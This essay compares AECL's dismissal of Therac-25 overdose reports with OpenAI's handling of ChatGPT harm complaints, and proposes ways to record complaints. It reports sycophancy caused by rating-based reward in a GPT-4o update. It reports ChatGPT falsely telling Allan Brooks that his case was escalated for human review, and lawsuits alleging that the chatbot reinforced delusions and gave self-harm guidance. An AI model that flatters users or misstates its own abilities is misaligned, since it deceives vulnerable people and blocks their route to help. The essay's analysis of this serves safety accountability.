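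For 20,000 treatments, the limit is about 1 in 6,700, which is 37,500 times AECL's figure of four in a billion. Hospitals would have needed 750 million treatments without an overdose to support AECL's figure from experience alone.

The rule also assumes that treatments are much alike. The Therac-25's editing defect appeared only when someone typed quickly, and the operator at Tyler had become faster with practice. Two years of safe treatments there were therefore poor evidence that the third year would be safe.

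AECL's replies also helped keep reports of harm off the Therac-25's record. When Fritz Hager asked about other overexposures in March 1986, AECL could leave out the Yakima case because it had already decided that the machine was not responsible.

### Weak follow-up and fear of lawsuits

FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents. AECL did look into some reports, since it sent an engineer to Hamilton and told Yakima that its Hazards Committee knew about the burn. But it seems to have had no rule requiring staff to open a case and make someone responsible for it when they received a worrying question. When Tim Still asked whether the beam could come on without scanning, AECL's engineers answered the technical question, and there is no sign that anyone asked why he wanted to know.

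Leveson and Turner think Still's call should have led to an extensive investigation. They also recommend a hazard log, a permanent record of every known or suspected danger, with the evidence and the company's response. Standards for safety-critical military projects already required one, but civilian companies kept them less often. A log at AECL would have recorded Still's question together with the "cursor up" faults of 1985 and the injury at Hamilton, though somebody would have had to notice that they might be related.

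There is less evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the denials. Lawyers for AECL and some hospitals attended the users' meeting in March 1987. One physicist's supervisor had warned him that the next victim "would own the centre" where the accident happened. But by then AECL had stopped denying that the machine could overdose people.

A letter AECL sent hospitals the previous April is more suggestive. After the second Tyler overdose, AECL told them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch beneath it, without explaining what could happen to a patient if they didn't. The FDA objected that AECL had described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL may have written the letter that way to avoid admitting anything, or because it still thought of the problem as an inconvenience, which is how the FDA read the letter's tone.

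The letter to Yakima is evidence against the explanation that AECL dismissed reports because it feared lawsuits. A company worried mainly about being sued would have had reason to send a short, noncommittal reply, but AECL sent two pages of technical claims that a plaintiff's expert could attack. Fear of liability better explains what AECL left out of its notices than why it believed the machine was safe. There is little evidence of legal pressure in 1985 beyond the threatening phone call that Still remembered.

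### How much one report should have counted

If AECL's analysis had been certainly correct, its engineers would have been right to doubt a report of a burn. The example below uses two figures from the sources, and the other inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the reasoning works.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses per treatment, if the analysis is right | 4 x 10^-9 | AECL's figure for "computer selects wrong mode" |
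| Treatments at the site | 20,000 | Rose, for Kennestone |
| Share of overdoses that someone reports | One half | Assumed |
| False reports expected in 20,000 treatments | 0.002 | Assumed |
| Chance, before any report, that the analysis is wrong | 1% | Assumed |
| Overdoses per treatment, if the analysis is wrong | 1 in 100,000 | Assumed |

Leveson and Turner quote AECL's figure without a unit, so treating it as a per-treatment figure is a further assumption. Applying it to every kind of overdose is also an assumption.

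Suppose first that the analysis is certainly right. In 20,000 treatments, we would expect 0.00008 overdoses, 0.00004 genuine reports and 0.002 false ones. The chance that a given report is genuine is then 0.00004 / 0.00204, or about 2%, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that the heating pad was the more likely cause.

No analysis is certain to be right, though. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then:

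P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The paper is about global catastrophes, such as the supposed danger from particle colliders, but its formula applies to any risk. With the numbers above, the chance of an overdose in one treatment is about 1 in 10 million, 26 times AECL's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that AECL was wrong.

If the analysis is wrong, we would expect 0.2 overdoses in 20,000 treatments, leading to 0.1 genuine reports. With 0.002 false reports, that makes 0.102 in all. If the analysis is right, we would expect 0.00204 reports. A report is therefore 50 times more likely if the analysis is wrong, so when one arrives, the probability that the analysis is wrong rises from 1% to about 34% (odds of 50 to 99). The chance that the patient really received an overdose is also about 34%, whereas an engineer with complete faith in the analysis would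 calculate 2%.

A second report from another site with 20,000 treatments multiplies the odds by 50 again. They become 2,500 to 99, and the chance that the analysis is wrong rises to about 96%. (These sums treat the expected number of reports as the probability of one. A stricter calculation gives 31% and 95%.)

The result depends most on the rate of false reports. The assumed rate is one in ten million treatments, which might be right for a deep, unexplained burn but is too low for red skin, a common side effect of radiation. If false reports were ten times as common, the first report would raise the chance that the analysis was wrong to only about 6%, and the second to about 27%. Given what an overdose does to a patient, a 6% chance would still be reason to investigate, but it would be too low to conclude that the machine was at fault.

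Starting with only a 1% chance that AECL's safety analysis was flawed is generous to AECL. Ord and colleagues estimate from journal retraction rates that between 0.1% and 1% of scientific papers contain a major flaw, and they regard this as a lower bound. AECL's analysis warranted more doubt than a typical paper because its analysts stated that they had left out software errors, even though the machine depended on software for its safety.

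### Overconfidence, poor communication or concealment

The example shows how confident people could dismiss a complaint in good faith. Overconfidence also fits much of what AECL did. Its engineers apparently took their failure to reproduce the fault at Tyler as support for what they already believed. They needed Hager to explain how to trigger it, which suggests they didn't already know about the danger.

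Overconfidence cannot explain why AECL told customers that there had been no other cases. Poor internal communication might explain the letter to Yakima, if the technical support supervisor who signed it did not know that a patient at Hamilton had been hurt. It is a weaker explanation for the denial at Tyler, which according to Hager came partly from the quality assurance manager, who should have known about Hamilton.

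Kroll and colleagues class the Therac-25 as a case of poor risk perception, which they distinguish from a culture of "no bad news", where staff know about a danger but keep it quiet. Their example of a "no bad news" culture is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department changed the assumptions in its model after the bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. Leveson and Turner report no comparable warning from inside AECL, though they saw few of its internal papers. The published evidence doesn't settle the FDA reviewer's question about what the company knew before the Tyler accidents.

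There is therefore no proof that AECL deliberately concealed a known software defect, and its conduct after the Hamilton accident is evidence that it did not. The company told the Canadian and US governments about the accident, and the FDA audited the repairs. It was less open with the hospitals. On 1 August 1985 it wrote to four American users, asking them to check the turntable by eye before each treatment, but did not mention that anyone had been injured. At the first users' meeting, in 1986, hospitals complained about getting incomplete information. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet".

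Most likely, AECL both sincerely believed that the machine could not do what patients described and routinely withheld news of injuries from its customers. Its staff could have done this without knowing about the defects, but the effect on Yakima was much the same as if they had known.

### The objection from hindsight

The danger is easier to see now than it was in 1985, when AECL had one odd question from Kennestone, one injury at Hamilton with a plausible mechanical cause, and tens of thousands of treatments that had apparently gone well. Yarborough's doctors did not recognise a radiation overdose, and Yakima's staff took weeks to decide that the stripes on their patient's skin were abnormal. Ed Miller of the FDA later wrote that testing was unlikely to find every error that occurred only when an operator acted within a very narrow window of time.

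This is a good defence against the charge that AECL should have found the defects in 1985. It also excuses much of AECL's first answer to Still, if he did not mention an injury, but not the letter of February 1986. By then the Hamilton clinic's consultant, the clinic's lawyer and the Canadian regulator had all asked for an independent check on the turntable, and AECL had admitted that it was unsure what had happened at Hamilton. Even without knowing about the counter defect, AECL could have told Yakima that another patient had been hurt, that the cause was uncertain, and that it could not rule out the machine.

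### Leveson's view in 2017

Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that engineers still trusted software too much. Many still replaced hardware interlocks with software, or put software in control of the interlocks they kept. Audit trails, which would have helped at Kennestone, had become common, but companies collected so much data that they often missed a growing danger until after a serious accident. Investigators still tended to blame operators. Leveson praised the FDA's first response to the Therac-25 but called its later follow-through weak.

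She was most critical of risk calculations like AECL's. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, someone had used one to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Managers and engineers often kept believing the calculation after the first accident, and sometimes after several. "For some reason," she wrote, people believe "in a calculated number more than actual experience".

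Her sample shows that having such a calculation is no reason to dismiss a report of harm. Because the sample consists of accidents, it cannot be used to estimate how often these calculations are right.

She recommends instead the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and does not allow predicted probabilities. She writes that the Navy lost one submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and had lost no SUBSAFE submarine since. Kroll and colleagues count one loss, the USS *Scorpion*, which went back to sea after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul. Losses fell sharply on either count, though the Navy also made changes other than rejecting predicted probabilities.

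## How AI companies have handled complaints of harm from chatbots

In 2025 people began telling OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, that long conversations with the chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public, so these complaints don't have to go through a hospital or distributor. The fullest account of the company's response is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Comparable detail about other AI companies is scarce, so it is unclear from this evidence whether OpenAI did better or worse than its competitors.

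### The emails of March 2025

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said this had put the new behaviour "on our radar".

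The people who sent the emails seem to have been enthusiastic, so readers had to infer that something might be wrong. Altman at least wanted to know what had prompted the emails, whereas nobody at AECL seems to have asked why Tim Still raised his question in 1985.

But OpenAI could not easily find out how common such conversations were. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations.

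Some OpenAI employees had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 the company supplied its language model to Replika, an app that let people create chatbot companions, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her colleagues disagreed about whether to restrict what adults could do with the model. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

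OpenAI also had newer evidence. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The researchers published this in March 2025, the same month as the emails, and suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months.

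Their objection to the study was reasonable, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more. But it was a weaker reason to drop the reminder, which would have done little harm even if the study was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users even when flattery or agreement is bad for them.

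The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets and in an A/B test, where a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results with those for the old one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users given the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

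The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI also says that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

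OpenAI had favourable numbers for the update, but a few expert testers were uneasy about it and had no measurements to support their concern. The company relied on the numbers and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. A week later it admitted that this had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other measures could not detect.

Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, four days after the release began, it started to restore the previous version, which took about another day.

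The nature of the complaints helps explain why OpenAI responded so quickly. Many people were complaining in public at once, and anyone at OpenAI could check their claims by asking the chatbot a silly question. A report that someone had spent weeks in a private delusion was much harder to confirm and less likely to draw public attention.

The withdrawal also did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", but Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

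OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. These changes addressed what had gone wrong before the release, but not what happened when a user reported harm afterwards.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, became delusional in May 2025, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. According to Fortune (2025), he had no history of mental illness. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT led him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, that the world's fate depended on him, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency. He came out of the delusion with help from Gemini, Google's chatbot.

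With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole exchange, which runs to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks tried to report it.

Brooks first tried to report the problem to OpenAI through ChatGPT. When he typed that someone had to report this to OpenAI immediately, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". He asked whether that was true, and it said that his distressed language had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had triggered another one manually. A few hours later he asked about his report, and ChatGPT replied that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

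ChatGPT had made all this up. It could not request a human review or check whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT could do neither.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He said the experience had "a severe psychological impact" on him, that he feared others might be less lucky, and that he could send full transcripts. He described the supposed security discoveries and how ChatGPT had encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. After an exchange with an automated screening system, he received a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.

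Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. He wrote that it was "a serious report of psychological harm" and that he wanted the company's safety or legal staff to see it. OpenAI's next reply was a generic message about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact, and encouraged him to click thumbs-down on bad answers. Brooks wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but OpenAI still did not engage with the details. After several emails, he had no sign that his report had reached anyone who could act on it.

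Adler accepts that OpenAI gets an enormous number of questions and that many of its support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. This could excuse a slow reply, or even the first irrelevant one, but not the message about hallucination, because by then Brooks had explained plainly what the staff had misunderstood.

Adler is a public critic of AI companies' safety work, and Brooks has since sued OpenAI. But their account relies very little on memory, because the chats and emails exist in writing. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. This shows that the company had the means to recognise the problem once someone pointed it to the right conversation, though not that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag in May 2025.

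ChatGPT misled at least one other user about reaching OpenAI. Adler mentions a man in distress who believed he was sending messages to the company's executives through the chatbot. He died in April 2025 after provoking police to shoot him. A user who believed the chatbot would have had no reason to try another channel, as Brooks did when he became suspicious.

### Later changes and the chat-review team

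OpenAI made larger changes from August 2025. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and OpenAI updated it in October to recognise distress better. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. The company also started searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and offered alerts to parents whose children showed signs of planning to hurt themselves.

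The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Brooks's delusion had developed that way. OpenAI later gave its models summaries of safety-related context and tested them across several conversations. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

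Common Sense Media was much less satisfied a year later. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group tested OpenAI's product for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. The group had taken part in the favourable comparison of GPT-5, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as mere hostility to the company.

OpenAI also relies on people to read some conversations. Its *Helping people when they need it most* says that when OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. For users who express suicidal intent, it describes relying on the model, which is trained to direct them to professional help such as a crisis line. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go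 through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

More reviewers would help with that backlog, but they might not have helped Brooks. Reviewers look for dangerous conversations among everything users write. Brooks had already found one and was offering it to OpenAI, and he needed someone in support to pass it on.

Commercial pressure worked against some of these changes. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. The same month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let customers choose friendlier personalities again.

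### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical instructions. His parents sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

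OpenAI still contested the lawsuit. According to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the parents' complaint included only selected parts of the chats, which needed more context. OpenAI said its response to the lawsuit contained "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

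In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Brooks's case. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December.

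The plaintiff in that article is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide. He told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. He said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The court will have to decide how much these conversations contributed to Mathias's death.

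Some of the people allegedly harmed were not chatbot users. In August 2025, Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, and a judge has allowed the case to proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate has sued separately.

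In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act "for months". The two sides dispute when the company knew, as AECL and the hospital physicists did over the Georgia lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

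State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its product was safe. The states also allege that whistleblowers and other insiders had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers. If the states can prove this, it would matter more than any single injury, because it would show that the company had been warned and did not respond adequately.

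### Where the comparison with the Therac-25 holds

AECL and OpenAI both relied on checks that could not have detected the failure people were reporting. AECL's safety analysis left out software errors, and OpenAI's tests left out sycophancy. Good results from these checks were therefore no reason to doubt the reports. OpenAI recognised its mistake within a week, while AECL was still promising improvements of "many orders of magnitude" more than a year after the first overdose.

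Both products also falsely reassured the people relying on them. The Therac-25's console displayed a low dose during an overdose, and ChatGPT told Brooks that OpenAI would review his case. The chatbot's error was worse in one way, because it could have stopped him from complaining to anyone else.

The people who complained were isolated from one another. The hospital at Yakima did not know about the injury at Hamilton, and Brooks had only his own conversation to go on. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI was better placed to see a pattern than any one user, just as AECL had been better placed than any one hospital. By the time Brooks wrote to OpenAI, its leaders had received the March emails and the company had withdrawn an update because it was sycophantic, but nothing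 in the replies he got suggests that support staff had been told to look out for cases like his.

OpenAI also failed to follow up, but where AECL told hospitals that its machine could not have caused the injury, OpenAI's support team never denied what Brooks said and instead answered questions he had not asked. A complainant can at least check a denial, whereas Brooks could not tell whether anyone had considered his complaint.

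### Where the comparison fails

Only eleven Therac-25s were in use, so AECL could have sent an engineer to every site that reported an injury. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of ChatGPT conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so that rate would mean 560,000 people. No company could investigate that many cases individually.

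The figure also doesn't show how many people the chatbot harmed. Psychosis and suicide occur without chatbots, but very few things other than radiation could have caused the deep burns at Tyler, so one report of psychosis is much weaker evidence about its cause than one report of a deep burn. If a hypothetical one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, that would include 80,000 of 800 million users, and some of them would be talking to ChatGPT as they became ill.

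Mental health professionals told the *Times* that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. A chatbot that makes an existing vulnerability worse still does harm, and the victim's medical history will make it easy to blame something else. OpenAI may be right about Adam Raine's circumstances, but that would not show that ChatGPT played no part.

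Investigators of chatbot complaints have evidence that AECL's engineers lacked. The Therac-25 recorded very little, while Brooks could offer OpenAI a full transcript. Transcripts are harder to get for people who never used the account, such as the woman who needed a court order to get her ex-boyfriend's logs. A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, though not what someone would have done without it. OpenAI could have read Brooks's transcript and corrected the false claims about escalation without first deciding what had caused his delusion.

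Fixing a chatbot is also more contentious than fixing the Therac-25. No patient wanted a radiation overdose, but many users liked the warmth that seems to have harmed others, and some said that losing it with GPT-5 felt like losing a friend. AECL left hospitals waiting months for repairs, while OpenAI can change its model for everyone in about a day. OpenAI then hears from users who preferred the old model, and they show up in its measures of daily use more clearly than someone like Brooks does.

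## Receiving a complaint and recording it

A company can act on an account like Allan Brooks's only if the person who receives it recognises it as a report of harm and writes it down. Staff don't have to decide at this stage whether the complaint is true.

### Why monitoring does not replace complaints

AI companies already monitor their systems automatically, but this monitoring misses some incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of incident records from Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with the same number from its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, raised 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others.

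The 38.3% figure can't show what share of injuries to users a company's monitors would miss. In that figure, "people" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, and most of the incidents were service faults. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, half were slow or failing services, over a third were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a content filter that didn't work. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software, and monitoring may have improved since 2024. But one of the study's explanations also applies to such injuries. A monitor that counts failed requests can't detect a quick but bad answer, and users were often the ones who reported such answers.

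Chen and colleagues also found that 6.6% of people's reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. But staff passed 14.3% of people's reports from one team to another, compared with about 9% of automatic alerts, and took longer to fix the problems people had reported. Part of the reason is that an automatic alert often names the failing service and links to a repair guide, while a person can only describe what they saw. A good intake process adds some of the missing detail to a person's report.

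A more basic reason to want complaints is that monitoring can miss harm to users. OpenAI's automated tools scan for content that may be harmful or break its usage policies, but a lost job or a week without sleep happens outside the chat. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that companies may be unable to detect some incidents unless the people affected report them. Someone also has to decide in advance what a monitor should look for, whereas reports of adverse events can reveal new harms that no one had specified, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that companies and others who evaluate AI systems after release must take account of individual users' experiences, and cites an OpenAI update whose problems were exposed by users'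 complaints.

### Where complaints arrive

The feedback button beneath a chatbot's answer is the easiest channel to use, and it identifies the exact message, but many people don't see it as a place to report an injury. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) watched 13 eBay users try a prototype form. Some of those who had to report something serious passed over the thumbs-down icon, which they took for a vote, and looked for a reporting option or customer support. The test was small and about shopping, but users of other products could plausibly be confused in the same way. In ChatGPT, a user has to tap thumbs-down and then "Select an issue" to reach "Safety or Legal concern". Frik and colleagues also found that 8 of 40 popular products had no way to give feedback on their AI features. They recommend keeping the thumbs and adding a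 separate "Report a problem" option.

Support staff, unlike a button, can ask questions, but companies usually set up support for technical faults. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* explains that a virtual assistant answers first. It asks users for steps to reproduce the issue, timestamps and screenshots, and tells them to leave out personal or sensitive data, which rules out describing a mental breakdown. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant described support, user forums and direct contact with developers as ways of turning complaints away. Another had filed a formal disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing for more than a month. Two accounts can't show how common this is, though they resemble what happened to Brooks.

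People without an account can use a public web form, but most existing forms ask whether content broke a rule, which someone who has been hurt may not know. OpenAI's *Report Content* asks about policy violations and illegal content, and encourages anyone alleging illegality to name the law. It promises an acknowledgement, but it also makes people attest that their information is "truthful, accurate, and complete", which a worried parent may be unable to do. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* is similarly about content that breaks the law or the company's terms.

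Many people will complain to the deployer, because its name is on the product and they may never have heard of the developer. The deployer is then in the same position as the hospitals that used the Therac-25. If it summarises the complaint as "inaccurate response" before passing it on, the developer loses most of the information it needs. A developer can reduce this risk by contractually requiring deployers to forward harm complaints promptly and in the original words.

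Relatives and clinicians need their own way to report harm, because the person affected may not realise that anything is wrong. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 reports that The Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website. Relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90 of them. Loss of insight appeared more often in these second-hand reports than in first-hand ones, by 38 percentage points, and so did social isolation, by 54 points. All four reports that described a suicide were second-hand, since only someone else could have written them. Nobody verified the reports, and relatives may be more likely to write about severe cases. Even so, a company that listens only to account holders will miss people who can't complain for themselves. Staff can record what a relative tells them without revealing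 anything about the user's account.

Some of the eBay users wanted to report the problem to the chatbot itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let AI agents collect information about incidents and file reports, with filters to prevent floods of spurious reports. Such a tool could work well if it creates a real record and gives the user a reference number. A chatbot without one must say that it cannot pass anything on and link to a channel that can, rather than make a false promise like the one Brooks received. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe those features honestly. The tool should also send the user's own words, because a chatbot shouldn't write the only summary of a complaint about itself.

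### When a question is a complaint

AECL treated Tim Still's "rather odd questions" as a technical enquiry. People often ask such questions because they suspect a problem they can't prove. Someone who asks whether a chatbot could tell a person to stop taking medicine may be curious, or may have a brother who has just stopped. Support staff can usually find out by asking whether something happened. Staff should open a record before the person replies, because worried people don't always write back.

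Even a large company that gets a great many questions can do this, because it only needs to record those about whether the system could hurt someone or cause a serious loss. Many of these records will be two lines long. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had a similar difficulty two years after its launch, when it had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its definition of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes the remedy, a separate category called an "issue", which let editors keep a report of possible harm without claiming that the harm had occurred. A company can mark a question in the same way.

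### What to write down

A complaint record should include the complainant's own words, what the harm was and when it happened, the model version and settings, the conversation, what the complainant has consented to, and who else may be at risk. The complainant will know some of this, and the company should look up the rest.

The company may replace the model behind a product at any time, so the product's name doesn't identify the model. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Settings include memory, custom instructions, any personality the user chose and, in a deployer's product, the deployer's instructions to the model.

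Only 86 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied gave a month and year for the start of the harm. If a form requires an exact date, people will guess or not submit the report. Staff should record the date of the harm separately from the date of the conversation, because a delusion may develop over weeks.

The record should include the full conversation with the AI if the person is willing to share it, and staff should immediately stop the company's systems from deleting the related logs. Sexual material involving children is an exception, because sending it to a company may be a crime even if an AI generated it. Staff have to ask whether the complaint involves such material before they invite anyone to attach a file, and direct people who have it to the proper authority instead.

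The record should keep the complainant's account separate from staff's interpretations of it. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, pairs of clinically experienced raters who read the same reports agreed only 71% of the time on whether the person had delusions. A support agent who replaces a complaint with the label "delusional user" is making a judgement on which trained people can disagree, and nobody can check it later if the original is gone. Interpretations belong in a separate field, with a name and a time, and nobody should edit the account to match them.

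### Existing forms

Longpre and colleagues audited 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, run or proposed by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. The shortest form, which OpenAI uses for security researchers, had 7 fields, while one from the research organisation MITRE had 53. Most forms recorded the model's name but not its version or how the user had accessed it, except perhaps in a free-text box. Many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know that some of these systems existed. Most of the systems are for people who look for flaws professionally, so an injured user would probably have even more trouble finding them.

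The audit led to a new form, FLARE-AI, which the team revised after consulting 49 experts. Reporters can use it for any flaw or hazard, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and one report can go to several organisations. They first answer whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether child sexual abuse material is involved. Their answers determine which later questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are required. Contact details are optional, and reporters can answer "unknown" if they don't recognise the model.

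Sidhu and colleagues propose a template for reporting to an outside body, which gives the incident a number and links the initial, follow-up and final reports. The template requires a name, an affiliation, and the model's name and version. For dates and numbers of people affected, the reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The reporter describes the incident under the instruction "Avoid causal explanations" and gives suspected causes in a later section.

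FLARE-AI is the better model for the form the public sees, because a frightened relative could not complete the template's required fields. The template is better for the company's internal record, where staff will add facts over several weeks and need to know which are guesses. There is little evidence of how well either works in practice. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws, but Longpre and colleagues did not measure its effect on the number of reports.

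### Detail, abandoned forms and privacy

Each added question on a complaint form may help an investigator, but it may also make someone give up. Frik and colleagues found that long forms and mandatory questions could discourage people, and that filing a legal complaint usually took more effort than giving ordinary feedback. They did not measure how many people abandoned a form. A sensible compromise is to ask first for a few sentences about what happened and optional contact details, save those at once, and put the remaining questions on a second page. The company can fill in the version and settings itself.

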